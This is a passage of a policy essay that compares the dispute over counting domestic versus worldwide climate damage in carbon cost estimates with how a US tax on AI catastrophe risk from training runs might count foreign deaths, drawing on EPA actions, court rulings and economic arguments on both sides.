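His reason is uncertainty about how far emissions are changing the climate, how warming affects the economy, future population and growth in every country, and the right discount rate. These difficulties are real, and the swing from $1 to $190 shows how much the estimate depends on them. But they support a wide range of values, and the analysis gives carbon no dollar value while counting a rule's other costs and benefits in dollars. Dena Adler of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University that favours cost-benefit analysis,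 told The Straits Times for *Trump administration repeals carbon emission limits for power plants at G-20 meeting* that EPA had treated the harm as essentially zero. She compared this to an insurance agent calling a house fire costless because nobody knows the exact damage.

Clark's reasoning would also rule out a tax on AI catastrophe risk, however deaths were counted. Scientists have measured warming for more than a century, but nobody has measured how much one training run adds to the chance of extinction. An official who finds the carbon figures too uncertain to use would have to find the base case too uncertain as well, whether the charge came to $3.4 billion or $82 billion.

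### What EPA has done since

EPA's analysis of its June 2025 proposal to repeal limits on carbon from power plants put no dollar value on climate damage, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The agency did the same when it moved to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the basis for its limits for cars and trucks. E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding* contrasts this with the first Trump administration, which did use a much smaller carbon value.

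In February 2026, EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion (EPA, 2026). *Clean Air Act* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, reports that after costs such as extra fuel and repairs, EPA's four scenarios ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion between 2027 and 2055. EPA also estimated that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions over those years, but its dollar figures left out the climate damage from those emissions and the health effects of the extra soot and smog.

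The missing climate damage from 8.3 billion tonnes would be about $58 billion at $7 a tonne, $420 billion at $51, and $1.6 trillion at $190. These estimates ignore discounting and the rise in the value of a tonne over time, which would change the totals in opposite directions. EPA could have used its 2019 domestic figure of $7 and still reported a large gain in its best scenario. At the $190 it published in 2023, the damage would have exceeded the gain in every scenario.

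EPA then repealed most of the 2024 carbon limits on power plants, in a rule published on 17 September and effective 16 November. EPA (2026) claimed the repeal would save more than $300 billion, while the Biden administration's EPA had expected the limits to bring $370 billion in net benefits. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) describes the repeal as narrow and based on the cost and readiness of carbon capture. At the same time, EPA proposed to withdraw the remaining limits on the broader theory that "air pollution" in the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers local or regional exposure but not global climate change.

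That theory has moved the dispute over scope from cost-benefit analysis to the interpretation of the statute. If the courts accept it, the damage value per tonne will hardly matter for these rules, because EPA will have no power to act on global harm. EPA also argues that its rules are futile, since even eliminating all emissions from American power plants would barely change the climate. That would be a weak argument against a corrective tax, because the tax can be large even when the added risk is small. The base-case training run adds only one chance in a million of catastrophe, and the domestic charge for it is still $3.4 billion.

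No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either repeal. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes two sets of challenges in the federal appeals court in Washington, one from 17 health and environmental groups and one from a coalition that includes 24 states. On 5 October 2026, a panel of that court refused to suspend the repeal of the finding while young plaintiffs pursue their case (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). Health and environmental groups challenged the power-plant repeal within hours of its publication.

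### What earlier courts decided about scope

The clearest ruling for a global count is Zero Zone v. Department of Energy, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in August 2016. Makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards, arguing partly that the department had compared global benefits with costs to Americans alone, even though the statute refers to national energy conservation. The judges accepted the department's answer that saving energy at home has effects abroad and that it could reasonably consider them. They also noted that the manufacturers had identified no foreign costs the department had missed.

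In California v. Bernhardt (2020), a federal judge in California struck down the Interior Department's repeal of limits on the release of methane, another greenhouse gas, from oil and gas wells on public land. The department had justified the repeal with a value for methane that counted only domestic damage. The judge found that this figure ignored the best available science and left out harms that affect Americans, including harm to the millions who live abroad, to American companies' overseas assets and to the trading partners Americans depend on. Because she found the figure inadequate even as a count of harm to Americans, the ruling doesn't establish that agencies must count harm to foreigners for its own sake. Her decision would have restored the limits, but three months later a federal court in Wyoming threw out most of them.

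In February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana barred agencies from using the $51 figure, partly because the working group had counted global damage without authority from Congress. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and later dismissed the case because the suing states had not shown that the estimate by itself injured them.

These rulings leave agencies a good deal of discretion to choose a domestic or global count. The court in Zero Zone allowed a global count that the agency had explained, and the judge in Bernhardt rejected a domestic count that the agency had explained badly. Neither court held that the law always requires one or the other. Agencies may now have less discretion, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a phrase like "national energy conservation" means.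 They still defer to agencies on many questions of fact, but whose harm a statute covers looks much more like a question of law.

In a 2015 article, *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Arden Rowell argued that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, so they must find authority in a statute before they count effects on foreigners. On this view, a working group cannot settle the question for the whole government, because the answer may differ from one statute to the next.

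The argument is strong where a statute is silent, but some statutes do address harm abroad. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA act against American pollution that endangers people in another country, provided that country gives the United States essentially the same rights. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to recognise the "worldwide and long-range character of environmental problems". A supporter of global counting can cite these provisions as evidence that Congress had foreigners in mind. An opponent can reply that Congress mentions foreigners when it wants to protect them, so its silence in other statutes suggests it did not intend to protect them there. Rowell's point holds either way, since both sides are arguing about what Congress authorised.

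### Why a tax would be different

A federal tax on AI catastrophe risk would need an act of Congress, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. This removes most of the legal difficulty, since Circular A-4 and M-25-27 are instructions from the president's staff to agencies and do not bind Congress. Rowell's objection would not apply either, because Congress, which grants agencies their authority, would itself choose whether to count domestic or global deaths.

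A developer also couldn't defeat the tax by showing that Congress had counted foreign deaths without a good explanation. The judge in Bernhardt faulted the Interior Department for its domestic figure, but the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions applies to agencies, not Congress. Courts require much less justification from Congress when it decides what to tax and at what rate, and the Supreme Court has long accepted taxes meant to change behaviour. Congress doesn't have to publish a cost-benefit analysis. Its staff estimate how much revenue a tax would raise, and members could vote for a rate of $3.4 billion or $13.3 billion per run without saying whose deaths it covers.

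Congress has already written one greenhouse gas charge into law. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 imposed a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities, set at $900 a tonne for 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026. Congress did not explain in the act how it arrived at those amounts or whether they include damage abroad. No president could have lowered them by changing the official estimate of methane's damage. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034. A charge in statute is harder to reverse than the social cost of carbon, which presidents have changed by executive order three times since 2017, but a later Congress can still change it.

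The difference shrinks if Congress lets an agency calculate the tax. Because AI changes quickly, legislators might prefer to define the tax as the expected harm from a training run and have the Treasury or a safety regulator calculate it. If the act didn't specify whether to count deaths abroad, the agency would have to decide, the president could tell it what to decide, and developers could ask a court whether "harm" includes harm to foreigners. The dispute over carbon would then be repeated over AI, and the scope could change after every election. Congress could prevent this by writing the scope into the definition, for instance by counting the death of any person wherever they live. It would also have to fix the value per death, or an agency could lower the tax by reducing that value.

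## The case for counting only domestic deaths

Congress could write either scope into a tax on AI catastrophe risk. The main arguments for a domestic scope come from the dispute over carbon. Gayer and Viscusi (2016) made the fullest case in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*. Mannix and Dudley (2014) had submitted a more political version to the White House in *Public Interest Comment on The Interagency Technical Support Document*. Under President George W. Bush, Dudley had run the White House office that reviews regulations. Neither paper is about AI, so the AI figures below are again illustrations based on the base case and a US value of $10 million per death.

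These writers ask what one government should do when its own people bear the whole cost of a policy and nobody else contributes. They don't claim that foreign lives matter less, and Gayer and Viscusi agree that a policy designed for the whole world would charge emitters for the damage they do everywhere.

### Matching payers and beneficiaries

Gayer and Viscusi argue that the principles of cost-benefit analysis cannot settle who has standing, meaning whose benefits and costs count, and that the answer has to come from a society's laws and the ethical consensus behind them. In standard American practice, analysts add up the benefits to people in the political jurisdiction that bears the cost. A state that pays to clean a river counts the gains to its own residents and leaves out gains to people downstream in the next state.

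That state will clean the river less than would be best for the country. The federal government can correct this with a matching grant. If it pays 40 cents of every dollar, the state pays only 60 cents and buys more cleaning, and taxpayers downstream, who also benefit, help pay for it. No world government pays the United States to cut its emissions. Gayer and Viscusi conclude that American analysts should stop at the amount of emissions cuts that is best for Americans.

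Suppose a training run in the base case would earn its American owners $5 billion. The company goes ahead under the domestic charge of $3.4 billion, but drops the run under a global count that scales foreign values to income, which raises the charge to $13.3 billion. Americans then lose $1.6 billion, which is the profit minus the expected harm to themselves, and people abroad avoid $9.9 billion of expected harm. On the matching argument, Americans should not have to fund that gain alone. If foreigners value their safety at $9.9 billion, their governments could replace the matching grant by paying the United States between $1.6 billion and $9.9 billion to stop the run, which would leave both sides better off.

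The obvious objection is that a corrective tax is meant to charge people for harm they do, whereas under the matching argument the absence of harm counts as a gift. When a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill, the government counts their illness without first asking them to help pay for a filter. A defender can reply that the factory and its neighbours share a government, which can impose duties on one for the sake of the other, while duties between countries come from agreements. This describes how governments behave fairly well, but it is much weaker as a reason for letting a company put strangers at risk without charge. The matching argument was made for public spending, and this is where it fits a tax least well.

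A second difficulty is that the payers and the residents are different groups. Foreign shareholders and customers would bear part of an American AI tax. Gayer and Viscusi argue that this does not give them standing, because standing depends on membership of the jurisdiction. Smokers who pay cigarette taxes, for example, get no special say over how the government spends the revenue. If so, the argument depends less on who pays than on whom the government represents.

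Gayer and Viscusi also rightly insist that an analyst who counts benefits worldwide must count costs worldwide. An AI charge that included foreign deaths would therefore have to be reduced by whatever outsiders abroad gain from the run, such as cheaper software or new medicines. If those gains came to $2 billion, the net global charge would fall from $13.3 billion to $11.3 billion, before subtracting any gains to outsiders at home.

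### Whom a government represents

Mannix and Dudley argue that an agency using a global figure would be in "the impossible position of acting contrary to the interests of U.S. citizens" while claiming to act for foreign countries. The governments of those countries had mostly declined in 2014 to restrain carbon to a comparable degree, so American officials would be claiming to represent foreigners better than the foreigners' own governments did. Mannix and Dudley call this deriving authority from the "non-consent of the non-governed".

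American law and practice offer some support for counting only domestic deaths. President Clinton's 1993 order on regulation refers to a system that works for "the American people". When EPA banned most asbestos products, a Canadian mining company complained that the agency had ignored the effect on foreign workers, and in 1991 a federal appeals court held that EPA did not have to consider people outside the country. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, researchers surveyed Americans about their losses, but not Canadians or Japanese. *What damages should the feds consider when regulating carbon?*, an opinion piece in The Hill by the former White House regulatory chief John Graham and three co-authors, argues that regulators' first duty is to the general welfare of the United States.

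In the base case, 340 of the 8,200 expected deaths are American, or about 4 per cent. Under the mandate argument, the American government is accountable for those 340 deaths and other governments are accountable for the rest. If the disaster would kill people only in a distant region, the American government would be accountable for none of the deaths.

Part of the argument weakens when it moves from carbon to AI. Nearly every country burns fossil fuel, so a government's failure to act on carbon is some evidence of its priorities. Few countries have a company that trains the most capable models. Portugal and Kenya have not taxed such training, but they have none to tax, so their inaction is no evidence of how much their people would pay to avoid the risk. A defender can still answer that these governments can negotiate. Mannix and Dudley wanted the global figure used in international talks,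 where they thought countries would bargain more productively over a common price for carbon than over national quotas. Governments could bargain over a common charge on AI risk in the same way.

Mannix and Dudley also aimed their argument at agencies. They allow that a global figure might be justified if other countries had promised to act in return and Congress had authorised it. An act of Congress would remove the worry about officials exceeding their powers, though members of Congress also answer only to American voters. The harder objection is that a government representing only Americans still represents some who care what happens to foreigners. Gayer and Viscusi accept that concern as a reason to give foreign harm partial weight.

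### One exception among many policies

Gayer and Viscusi found only one American regulatory analysis before the carbon estimates that had counted benefits to foreigners. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included Canadians and Mexicans in its estimate of the health effects of uranium milling. It also calculated effects in Europe and Asia but left them out of the comparison of costs and benefits. EPA counted nobody abroad in its own 1983 rule on uranium waste. It also regulated mercury and sulphur dioxide, which both drift across borders, without giving foreigners the same weight as Americans.

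Counting benefits to people worldwide makes the benefits of a carbon rule several times larger. If officials do this for one problem and not for others, spending shifts towards that problem even when Americans would gain more from spending elsewhere. Counting global benefits often had little effect on the rules that Gayer and Viscusi examined. For one set of fuel-economy standards, the Department of Transportation claimed $45.6 billion of climate benefits, of which Americans would receive $3.2 billion to $10.7 billion. But the standards cost $132.1 billion, and the department justified them mostly by other benefits.

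Preventing expected deaths is the only benefit of an AI charge, so no other benefits dilute the effect. If the government applied the US value to every death worldwide, it would give up as much as $82 billion to stop a run that threatens 340 expected American deaths, or $241 million for each American life. Scaling foreign values to income lowers that to $39 million. A highway department using the same $10 million value would refuse to spend even $11 million per life on guardrails. Americans could save many more of their own people by moving the money to roads.

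A supporter of global counting can reply that the guardrails involve no inconsistency. Nearly everyone who dies on American roads lives in America, so counting everyone would barely change the government's decisions about guardrails. The two counts differ much only for hazards that cross borders. This reply works for guardrails, but it commits the supporter to redoing the counts for mercury, sulphur dioxide and the losses of Canadian asbestos miners as well. Gayer and Viscusi warn that counting foreigners in every policy would shift resources in ways that the citizens who pay would not choose. Their complaint about inconsistency therefore supports having one rule, and it favours the domestic rule only because agencies already use it nearly everywhere.

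### Publishing the domestic figure

A milder position is that the government need only publish the domestic figure beside the global one. Fraas, Graham and colleagues, including Viscusi, take this view in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2023). They argue that voters and taxpayers have a right to know what a policy will do for the United States, and that agencies need both numbers because different statutes may call for different ones. In their view, the weight given to each figure should depend on the context and on policymakers' principles.

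The Treasury could easily publish the domestic share of an AI charge. If a run were charged $13.3 billion, the Treasury could state that $3.4 billion of it was for American deaths, so voters could see that about a quarter of the charge reflected the danger to themselves. For a model that endangered only a foreign region, the domestic figure would be zero, and voters would know that the tax was protecting other people.

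EPA said in 2022 that it wasn't presenting its domestic carbon figures as an alternative to the global ones because the domestic figures covered only some kinds of damage and left out losses that begin abroad and spread to Americans. Fraas and colleagues respond that EPA builds its global totals by adding up national estimates, so the totals have the same gaps. That is true of damage the models leave out everywhere, but not of spillovers. If a flood in Vietnam raises the price of shoes in Ohio, part of Vietnam's loss has moved to Ohio, so the American share can be too low even when the world total is right. A 2023 article in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, argues for publishing both numbers but accepts that a domestic figure alone would miss disrupted supply chains and damage to American businesses and military sites abroad.

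Fraas and colleagues also hoped that publishing two figures would stop the sudden reversals between administrations. But in 2025 the government withdrew its estimates altogether, which counts against that hope. A regulator can publish two benefit estimates and let readers choose between them, but a tax must charge each developer a single amount.

### How harm abroad reaches residents

The spillover objection accepts that only residents count but disputes how harm to them is calculated. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues list supply chains, American investments abroad and national security among the ways foreign climate damage reaches Americans. The researchers, most of them EPA economists writing in their own names, add that these spillovers still need research.

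This objection doesn't change the base case, because the event kills everyone. The domestic count already includes every American, and no survivors remain to suffer a trade slump. The objection matters for the regional disaster, where a strict domestic count gives zero. Suppose again that a run adds one chance in a million of an event that kills 10 million people in a low-income region. The table shows how much several kinds of spillover would add to the American charge, using invented assumptions to illustrate the scale of each.

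| How the disaster reaches Americans | Assumption if it happens | Added to the domestic charge |
|---|---|---|
| Americans living in the region die | 10,000 deaths | $0.1 million |
| US output falls | 1% for one year | $0.3 million |
| A war follows | 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million Americans | $10 million |
| A pathogen spreads | 1% of Americans die | $34 million |

Lost trade and the deaths of Americans overseas add little on these assumptions. War and disease add far more, because they kill people at home. Covid-19, first detected in China, killed more than a million Americans, so an outbreak of an engineered pathogen that began abroad could well become a domestic disaster. But the American charge would be close to zero for an event that stayed in its region, such as the failure of an AI system that ran another country's power and water supply.

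Adding deaths from a spreading pathogen also raises the global charge, because the disease would kill foreigners on its way. Spillovers therefore narrow the gap between the two counts but do not close it.

Whether a domestic count includes Americans overseas depends on how it defines "domestic". A count of residents excludes them and includes foreigners who live in the United States. The 2003 White House instructions refer to "citizens and residents", which covers both groups. If 5 million Americans live abroad, adding them raises the base-case charge by $50 million, or about 1.5 per cent.

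### Recent estimates of domestic carbon damage

The first Trump administration estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $7 of domestic damage, which gave domestic counting a reputation for making harm look negligible. Researchers soon disputed the number. In 2018, Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage* reported on the first country-by-country estimates, which put the American cost far above the official one.

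Kopits and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in October 2026, apply the same projections of population, growth and warming to several studies of temperature and national output. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a discount rate of about 2 per cent, they find damage to the United States of $10 to $65. Adding deaths from heat and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99. The first Trump administration's figure for the same year of emission was $8 at a 3 per cent rate. The lower discount rate explains part of the difference, but moving from 3 to 2 per cent multiplied the global estimate by only about 2.4, which would raise $8 to about $19. The rest comes from better evidence on damage, and they say that many kinds of damage are still missing.

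Bilal and Känzig (2025) reach a much higher estimate in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* Most earlier studies compare a country's output in its own hotter and cooler years, using a method that removes whatever affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead use natural swings in average global temperature, caused by events such as El Niño. They find that a 1°C swing lowers American output per head by more than 10 per cent at the peak of the effect. Using this result in a model of economic growth, they estimate domestic damage at $226 a tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union. The same procedure with local temperatures gives $22 and $28.

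They then compare the damage with the cost of cutting emissions. Acting alone and counting only damage to its own residents, the United States would gain by removing carbon from 86 per cent of its economy. The share falls to 30 per cent if the damage estimate is based on local temperature. Removing carbon from 23 per cent of the economy would pay for itself even if warming did no damage.

The domestic figure rose because the worldwide total rose, while the American share hardly changed, so this result does not prove that foreign harm spreads to the United States. Bilal and Känzig put worldwide damage at $1,367 a tonne, and the American share is about 17 per cent. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026), the local-temperature method gives a world figure of $149 and an American figure of $22, or about 15 per cent. They also find that losses passed on through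 trade cannot by themselves explain why their estimates are so large, and that about half of the effect comes from heat, drought, wind and heavy rain. In the formula for an AI charge, their higher total works like a higher probability of catastrophe.

Other economists are cautious about the size of the estimate. Kopits and colleagues left it out of their comparison because a single worldwide series makes it harder to separate the effect of temperature from other things that change over time. Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, place it at the upper end of the published range and note that *Nature* has retracted the study that was previously near the top. They are not neutral, since their own institute builds its forecasts on local temperatures. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*,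 replicated prominent studies of this kind and found the results fragile, though they do not doubt that emissions do harm.

Bilal and Känzig's estimates also have wide margins of error. Their 2026 article puts world damage at $1,207 a tonne, with a 95 per cent interval from $399 to $2,015. If the American share is 17 per cent, American damage at the bottom of that interval is about $68 a tonne, less than the $80 they give as the average cost of avoiding a tonne. Their evidence therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that acting alone pays.

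Carbon policy shows that a government can count only domestic harm and still have reason to act firmly if the total harm is large enough. Shulman and Thornley reason the same way about catastrophes when they count only American deaths. Bilal and Känzig add that the domestic figure is lower for smaller economies, so acting alone may not be worthwhile for smaller countries. A larger estimate of the total harm also does not help justify action by a country whose share of it is nearly zero.

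## The case for counting every death

People who favour a global count start from the purpose of a corrective tax, which is to charge for harm to outsiders. People in Lagos or Jakarta are not party to an American training run, yet a domestic count leaves foreign deaths, 96 per cent of the total in the base case, out of the developer's tax. The share of the full charge left out is smaller, about three-quarters, if the government scales the value it places on foreign deaths to income.

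### Charging for the whole harm

Federal officials gave this reason first when they chose to count carbon damage worldwide. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) calls emissions a global externality, meaning they harm people in other countries, and argues that the damage estimate "must incorporate the full (global) damages". The officials also addressed the legal concern that courts presume American statutes apply only within the country. Counting damage in Bangladesh doesn't make anyone there obey American law. An AI tax could work the same way, since only developers within reach of American law would owe it and deaths abroad would affect only the size of the bill.

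Leaving out foreign deaths distorts a developer's spending on safety as well as its decision to train. Suppose a developer could halve the base-case risk by spending $3 billion on testing and containment. If the tax counts only domestic deaths, the lower risk saves the developer $1.7 billion in tax, so it doesn't spend the money. If the tax counts global deaths, with the value placed on foreign lives scaled to income, the saving is about $6.7 billion, and the developer pays for the safeguards. They prevent 4,100 expected deaths, 170 of them American.

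Gayer and Viscusi deny that a national government must aim at global efficiency, and the efficiency argument can't settle that dispute. Efficiency means the largest total gain for some group of people, and somebody has to choose the group first. If the group is Americans alone, the safeguard costs $3 billion and is worth $1.7 billion. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014), a post on an environmental law blog, credits the legal scholars Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur with the point that counting foreign benefits is a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. They seem right. A government that has already decided to count everyone can use the efficiency argument to work out what to charge, but it needs some other reason to count them.

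### Harming people and failing to help them

Critics of global counting often describe it as generosity. In his testimony to Congress, Brookings' *The social costs of carbon*, Ted Gayer said that Americans do care about people beyond their borders, but that the government should make decisions on foreign aid openly and not bury them "in an obscure metric". Some writers who are friendlier to a global view use similar language. Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally About Environmental Policy* describes most of the benefits of American climate action as going to foreigners, while Americans generally bear the costs.

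Supporters reply that aid is the wrong comparison, because most people think their duty to help strangers is limited and their duty not to kill them is much stronger. An American who never gives to a malaria charity breaks no widely accepted rule, but one who poisons a river that flows into Mexico does, and the victims' nationality is no defence. On this view, a woman in Malawi whom an American AI system might kill has the same claim against its developer as a woman in Ohio. Counting her death would charge the developer for endangering her, without making her better off than she was before the training run.

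Whether a policy counts as aid or as avoiding harm depends on where the danger comes from. If an asteroid were heading for Indonesia, American money spent on deflecting it would be aid, because Americans did not cause the danger. American research that made a Chinese developer's models safer would also be aid to the extent that it protected people outside the United States. A tax on an American training run counts as avoiding harm, because the run itself creates the danger. Someone could therefore consistently use a domestic count for public spending, as Shulman and Thornley do for their package of protective measures, and a global count for the tax.

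This distinction is harder to apply to carbon, because nearly every country both emits it and is harmed by it. The most capable AI models, by contrast, come from developers in a handful of countries, and people elsewhere bear the risk without imposing a similar risk on others.

Governments have accepted a version of this duty towards each other. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State, and the United States took the complaint to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory to cause such injury in another. But it limited the rule to serious injury proven by clear and convincing evidence, and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would fail that test. Supporters of a global count have to argue that the moral duty covers risks as well as proven injuries.

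A critic might object that exposing a foreigner to a tiny risk is not the same as killing her, but the same objection applies to Americans. Each American's added risk is also one in a million, so if that is too small to create a claim, the domestic charge has no moral basis either. Airliners also expose foreign villagers to a tiny risk, and few people think this wrongs them. But that risk is mutual, because airlines from many countries fly over one another's villages, and treaties make airlines pay when a crash kills people on the ground.

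A duty not to kill is hard to reconcile with a tax. Taken strictly, it would forbid the run at any price. A $13.3 billion payment to the US Treasury would also compensate nobody in Malawi. A supporter who relies on this duty probably has to treat the tax as second best, useful because it makes the developer take foreign deaths into account. The duty is a good reason to count those deaths, but it doesn't settle how much money to put on each one.

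### A danger that no country has reason to price in full

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made a different argument in a May lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He calls human survival a global public good. If one country makes extinction less likely, every other country is safer, including those that paid nothing, so each government has reason to hope others will pay.

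Leigh writes the probability of extinction as π(A, D), where A is the world's stock of dangerous capability and D its stock of defences, such as safety research and monitoring. An effort M to reduce the danger works through both:

dπ/dM = (∂π/∂A × ∂A/∂M) + (∂π/∂D × ∂D/∂M)

Capability raises the risk and effort restrains capability, so the first product is negative. Defence lowers the risk and effort builds defence, so the second is negative too. A corrective tax would also work through both, because some developers would drop dangerous runs and others would buy safeguards. But a government that counts only its own residents counts only their share of the benefit when π falls. Even the United States, which has the largest share of any country at market exchange rates, would not gain enough to require the $3 billion safeguard, so no government acting only for its residents would require it.

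Leigh points out that firms and states take much of the gain from dangerous technology but "bear only a fraction of the downside". A tax that counts only domestic deaths corrects a firm's incentives for harm within the country, but it doesn't change the state's incentives. Leigh was speaking in Australia, which hosts none of the leading developers, so Australians' safety depends heavily on taxes that other governments set.

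He also stresses that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections either, and opponents of global counting treat that as a reason to leave them out. Yet domestic counts routinely include people who have never voted. Shulman and Thornley's main estimate, for example, covers Americans not yet born when the government would pay for the measures. A defender can coherently reply that those Americans will belong to the country one day, but that reply relies on membership and gives up the claim that only people with a voice should count.

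Leigh does not propose a tax and says he isn't advocating any single policy. His priorities for international action are shared norms, transparency and cooperation among national AI safety institutes. These fit his argument, because economists usually solve a public-goods problem by getting the beneficiaries to share the cost. Gayer and Viscusi could accept everything he says about underinvestment and still conclude that one country shouldn't pay the full price while the others pay nothing. Whether other countries would follow one that charged the full price is a separate question. If they wouldn't, the public-goods argument explains why the world's governments together charge too little, but the reason for any one of them to charge more has to come from the duty not to harm.

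### Counting what foreigners gain

Supporters of global counting have no good reason to refuse Gayer and Viscusi's demand that foreign gains count too. The hard part is to avoid subtracting gains the developer has already collected.

Suppose foreign customers pay a developer $4 billion for services that are worth $6 billion to them. The $4 billion in revenue already encourages the developer to train the model, so subtracting it from the charge would count it twice. The customers keep the other $2 billion as surplus. Economists can usually ignore this surplus when they set a tax on a good that people buy one unit at a time, because the last buyer pays about what the unit is worth to her. But a training run either happens or it doesn't, so a tax that stops it removes the whole surplus. A full account therefore subtracts the $2 billion from the charge.

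Other gains never reach the developer. A drug company might pay to use the model and find a treatment that is cheap to make. Once competition has pushed the drug's price down to cost, patients in Nigeria get most of the benefit and the developer earns nothing from them. Rival developers who learn from a published method also gain without paying the developer. In each case, only the difference the run makes should count. If another model would have led to the same drug a year later, the gain is one year of cheaper treatment.

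The table adds these gains to the base case using invented figures, in which foreign patients gain $1.5 billion on top of the customers' $2 billion, and Americans gain $2.5 billion for which nobody pays the developer.

| | Domestic count | Global count, foreign values scaled to income |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | $3.4 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Less unpaid gains to Americans | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
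| Less unpaid gains to foreigners | not counted | $3.5 billion |
| Charge | $0.9 billion | $7.3 billion |

The subtraction lowers both charges, and with these figures it raises the ratio of the global charge to the domestic one from about 4 to about 8. But if unpaid gains abroad came to more than $9.9 billion, or about $1.26 for each person outside the United States, the global charge would fall below the domestic one. A widely useful model could plausibly produce gains that large. Supporters of a global count therefore can't assume that it always leads to a higher tax, and a government that wanted to encourage AI might even prefer a global count.

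A government should also value foreign gains on the same basis as foreign losses, whatever basis it chooses. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon declined to give extra weight to losses in poor countries, partly because a full account would also have to give extra weight to the costs those countries bear. Similarly, a government would set an AI tax too high if it valued a Malawian's death at the US figure but valued her cheaper medicine at what she could afford to pay. How much money to put on a foreign death is a separate dispute.

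Supporters who rely on efficiency and those who rely on the duty not to harm disagree about whether one person's gains can offset another's risk. On the efficiency view, everyone's gains and losses go into one total, so a gain to a German patient offsets a risk to a Malawian farmer. Under the duty not to harm, the patient's gain doesn't count against the farmer's risk because she gets none of it, though her own gains might. In the base case, avoiding the risk is worth about 30 cents to an average Indian at income-scaled values, so a run that saved her a dollar on medicine would leave her better off by her own reckoning. A government could test whether nearly everyone at risk comes out ahead in this way, but that test is much harder to pass than a positive total because the poorest people are often the last to get new medicines or software.

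### Costs that fall on foreigners

The costs in federal analyses fall partly on foreigners, because companies pass the cost of a rule on to owners, workers or customers, some of them abroad, and agencies usually total these costs without separating out the foreign share. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Comments on the Consideration of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), a submission to EPA that several environmental groups also signed, cites an estimate that foreigners own about 40 per cent of American corporate equity once direct investment is included. This weakens the critics' argument, reported in Resources' *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions*, that global counting breaks with federal guidance and precedent by comparing worldwide benefits with American costs.

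In *Whose Interests Count?* (Legal Planet, 2022), the law professor Dan Farber argued that a government that consistently counted only American welfare would have to ignore regulatory costs that companies pass on to foreign investors and consumers. It would also have to include the domestic effects of damage abroad, and Farber knew of no good models that did this.

Farber's rule gives some odd results when applied to AI. Take the $5 billion run from the previous section, and suppose foreigners own 40 per cent of the developer. An ordinary domestic count lets the run go ahead. A strict one counts only the $3 billion of profit that goes to Americans, which is less than the $3.4 billion of harm to them. If the government could only permit or forbid the run, it would forbid it, and Americans would be better off by that count.

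A tax produces a stranger result. Under a $3.4 billion charge, the run goes ahead and the owners keep $1.6 billion, of which foreigners get $640 million. The strict domestic count gives no weight to foreigners' losses, so the government does best by raising the charge to just under $5 billion and taking nearly all of that $640 million. The run is no more dangerous than before, so the increase only collects money from people without standing. Few defenders of a domestic count would want this, although it seems to follow from Gayer and Viscusi's view that standing depends on membership of the jurisdiction.

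A defender of the domestic count could fix the inconsistency by excluding foreigners from both costs and benefits, even if the resulting tax were awkward. So Farber's point doesn't prove that governments must count foreign deaths, but it does show that the domestic count isn't the simple, established method it appears to be. In practice, the established method mixes worldwide costs with American benefits. The White House budget office asked analysts to treat foreigners consistently in both when it drafted its short-lived 2023 instructions.

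### Whether voters agreed to pay

The most important political objection is that American voters never agreed to give up income for the safety of people abroad. Part of the answer is that the tax goes to the Treasury, which can spend it at home. If a run earns $20 billion and the charge is $13.3 billion, the run goes ahead and the developer pays the Treasury. Americans give something up only on runs whose profits lie between the domestic and global charges, such as the $5 billion run.

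Supporters also reply that people abroad haven't consented to the risk. Americans can vote out a Congress that lets developers endanger them, but people in Malawi can't. A majority's approval doesn't normally entitle a group to harm outsiders. Even if voters in an upstream town agreed unanimously to dump sewage in the river, the town downstream would still have a grievance.

Counting effects worldwide had firmer democratic support in carbon policy than it has for AI. According to Legal Planet, the United States ratified the United Nations climate convention, which commits it to cut emissions and cooperate with other countries. The Institute for Policy Integrity reads the convention as an agreement to weigh effects worldwide. No comparable treaty covers the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a global count for AI would have to rest on the moral argument and a vote in Congress. An open vote would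 answer Gayer's complaint about hidden aid.

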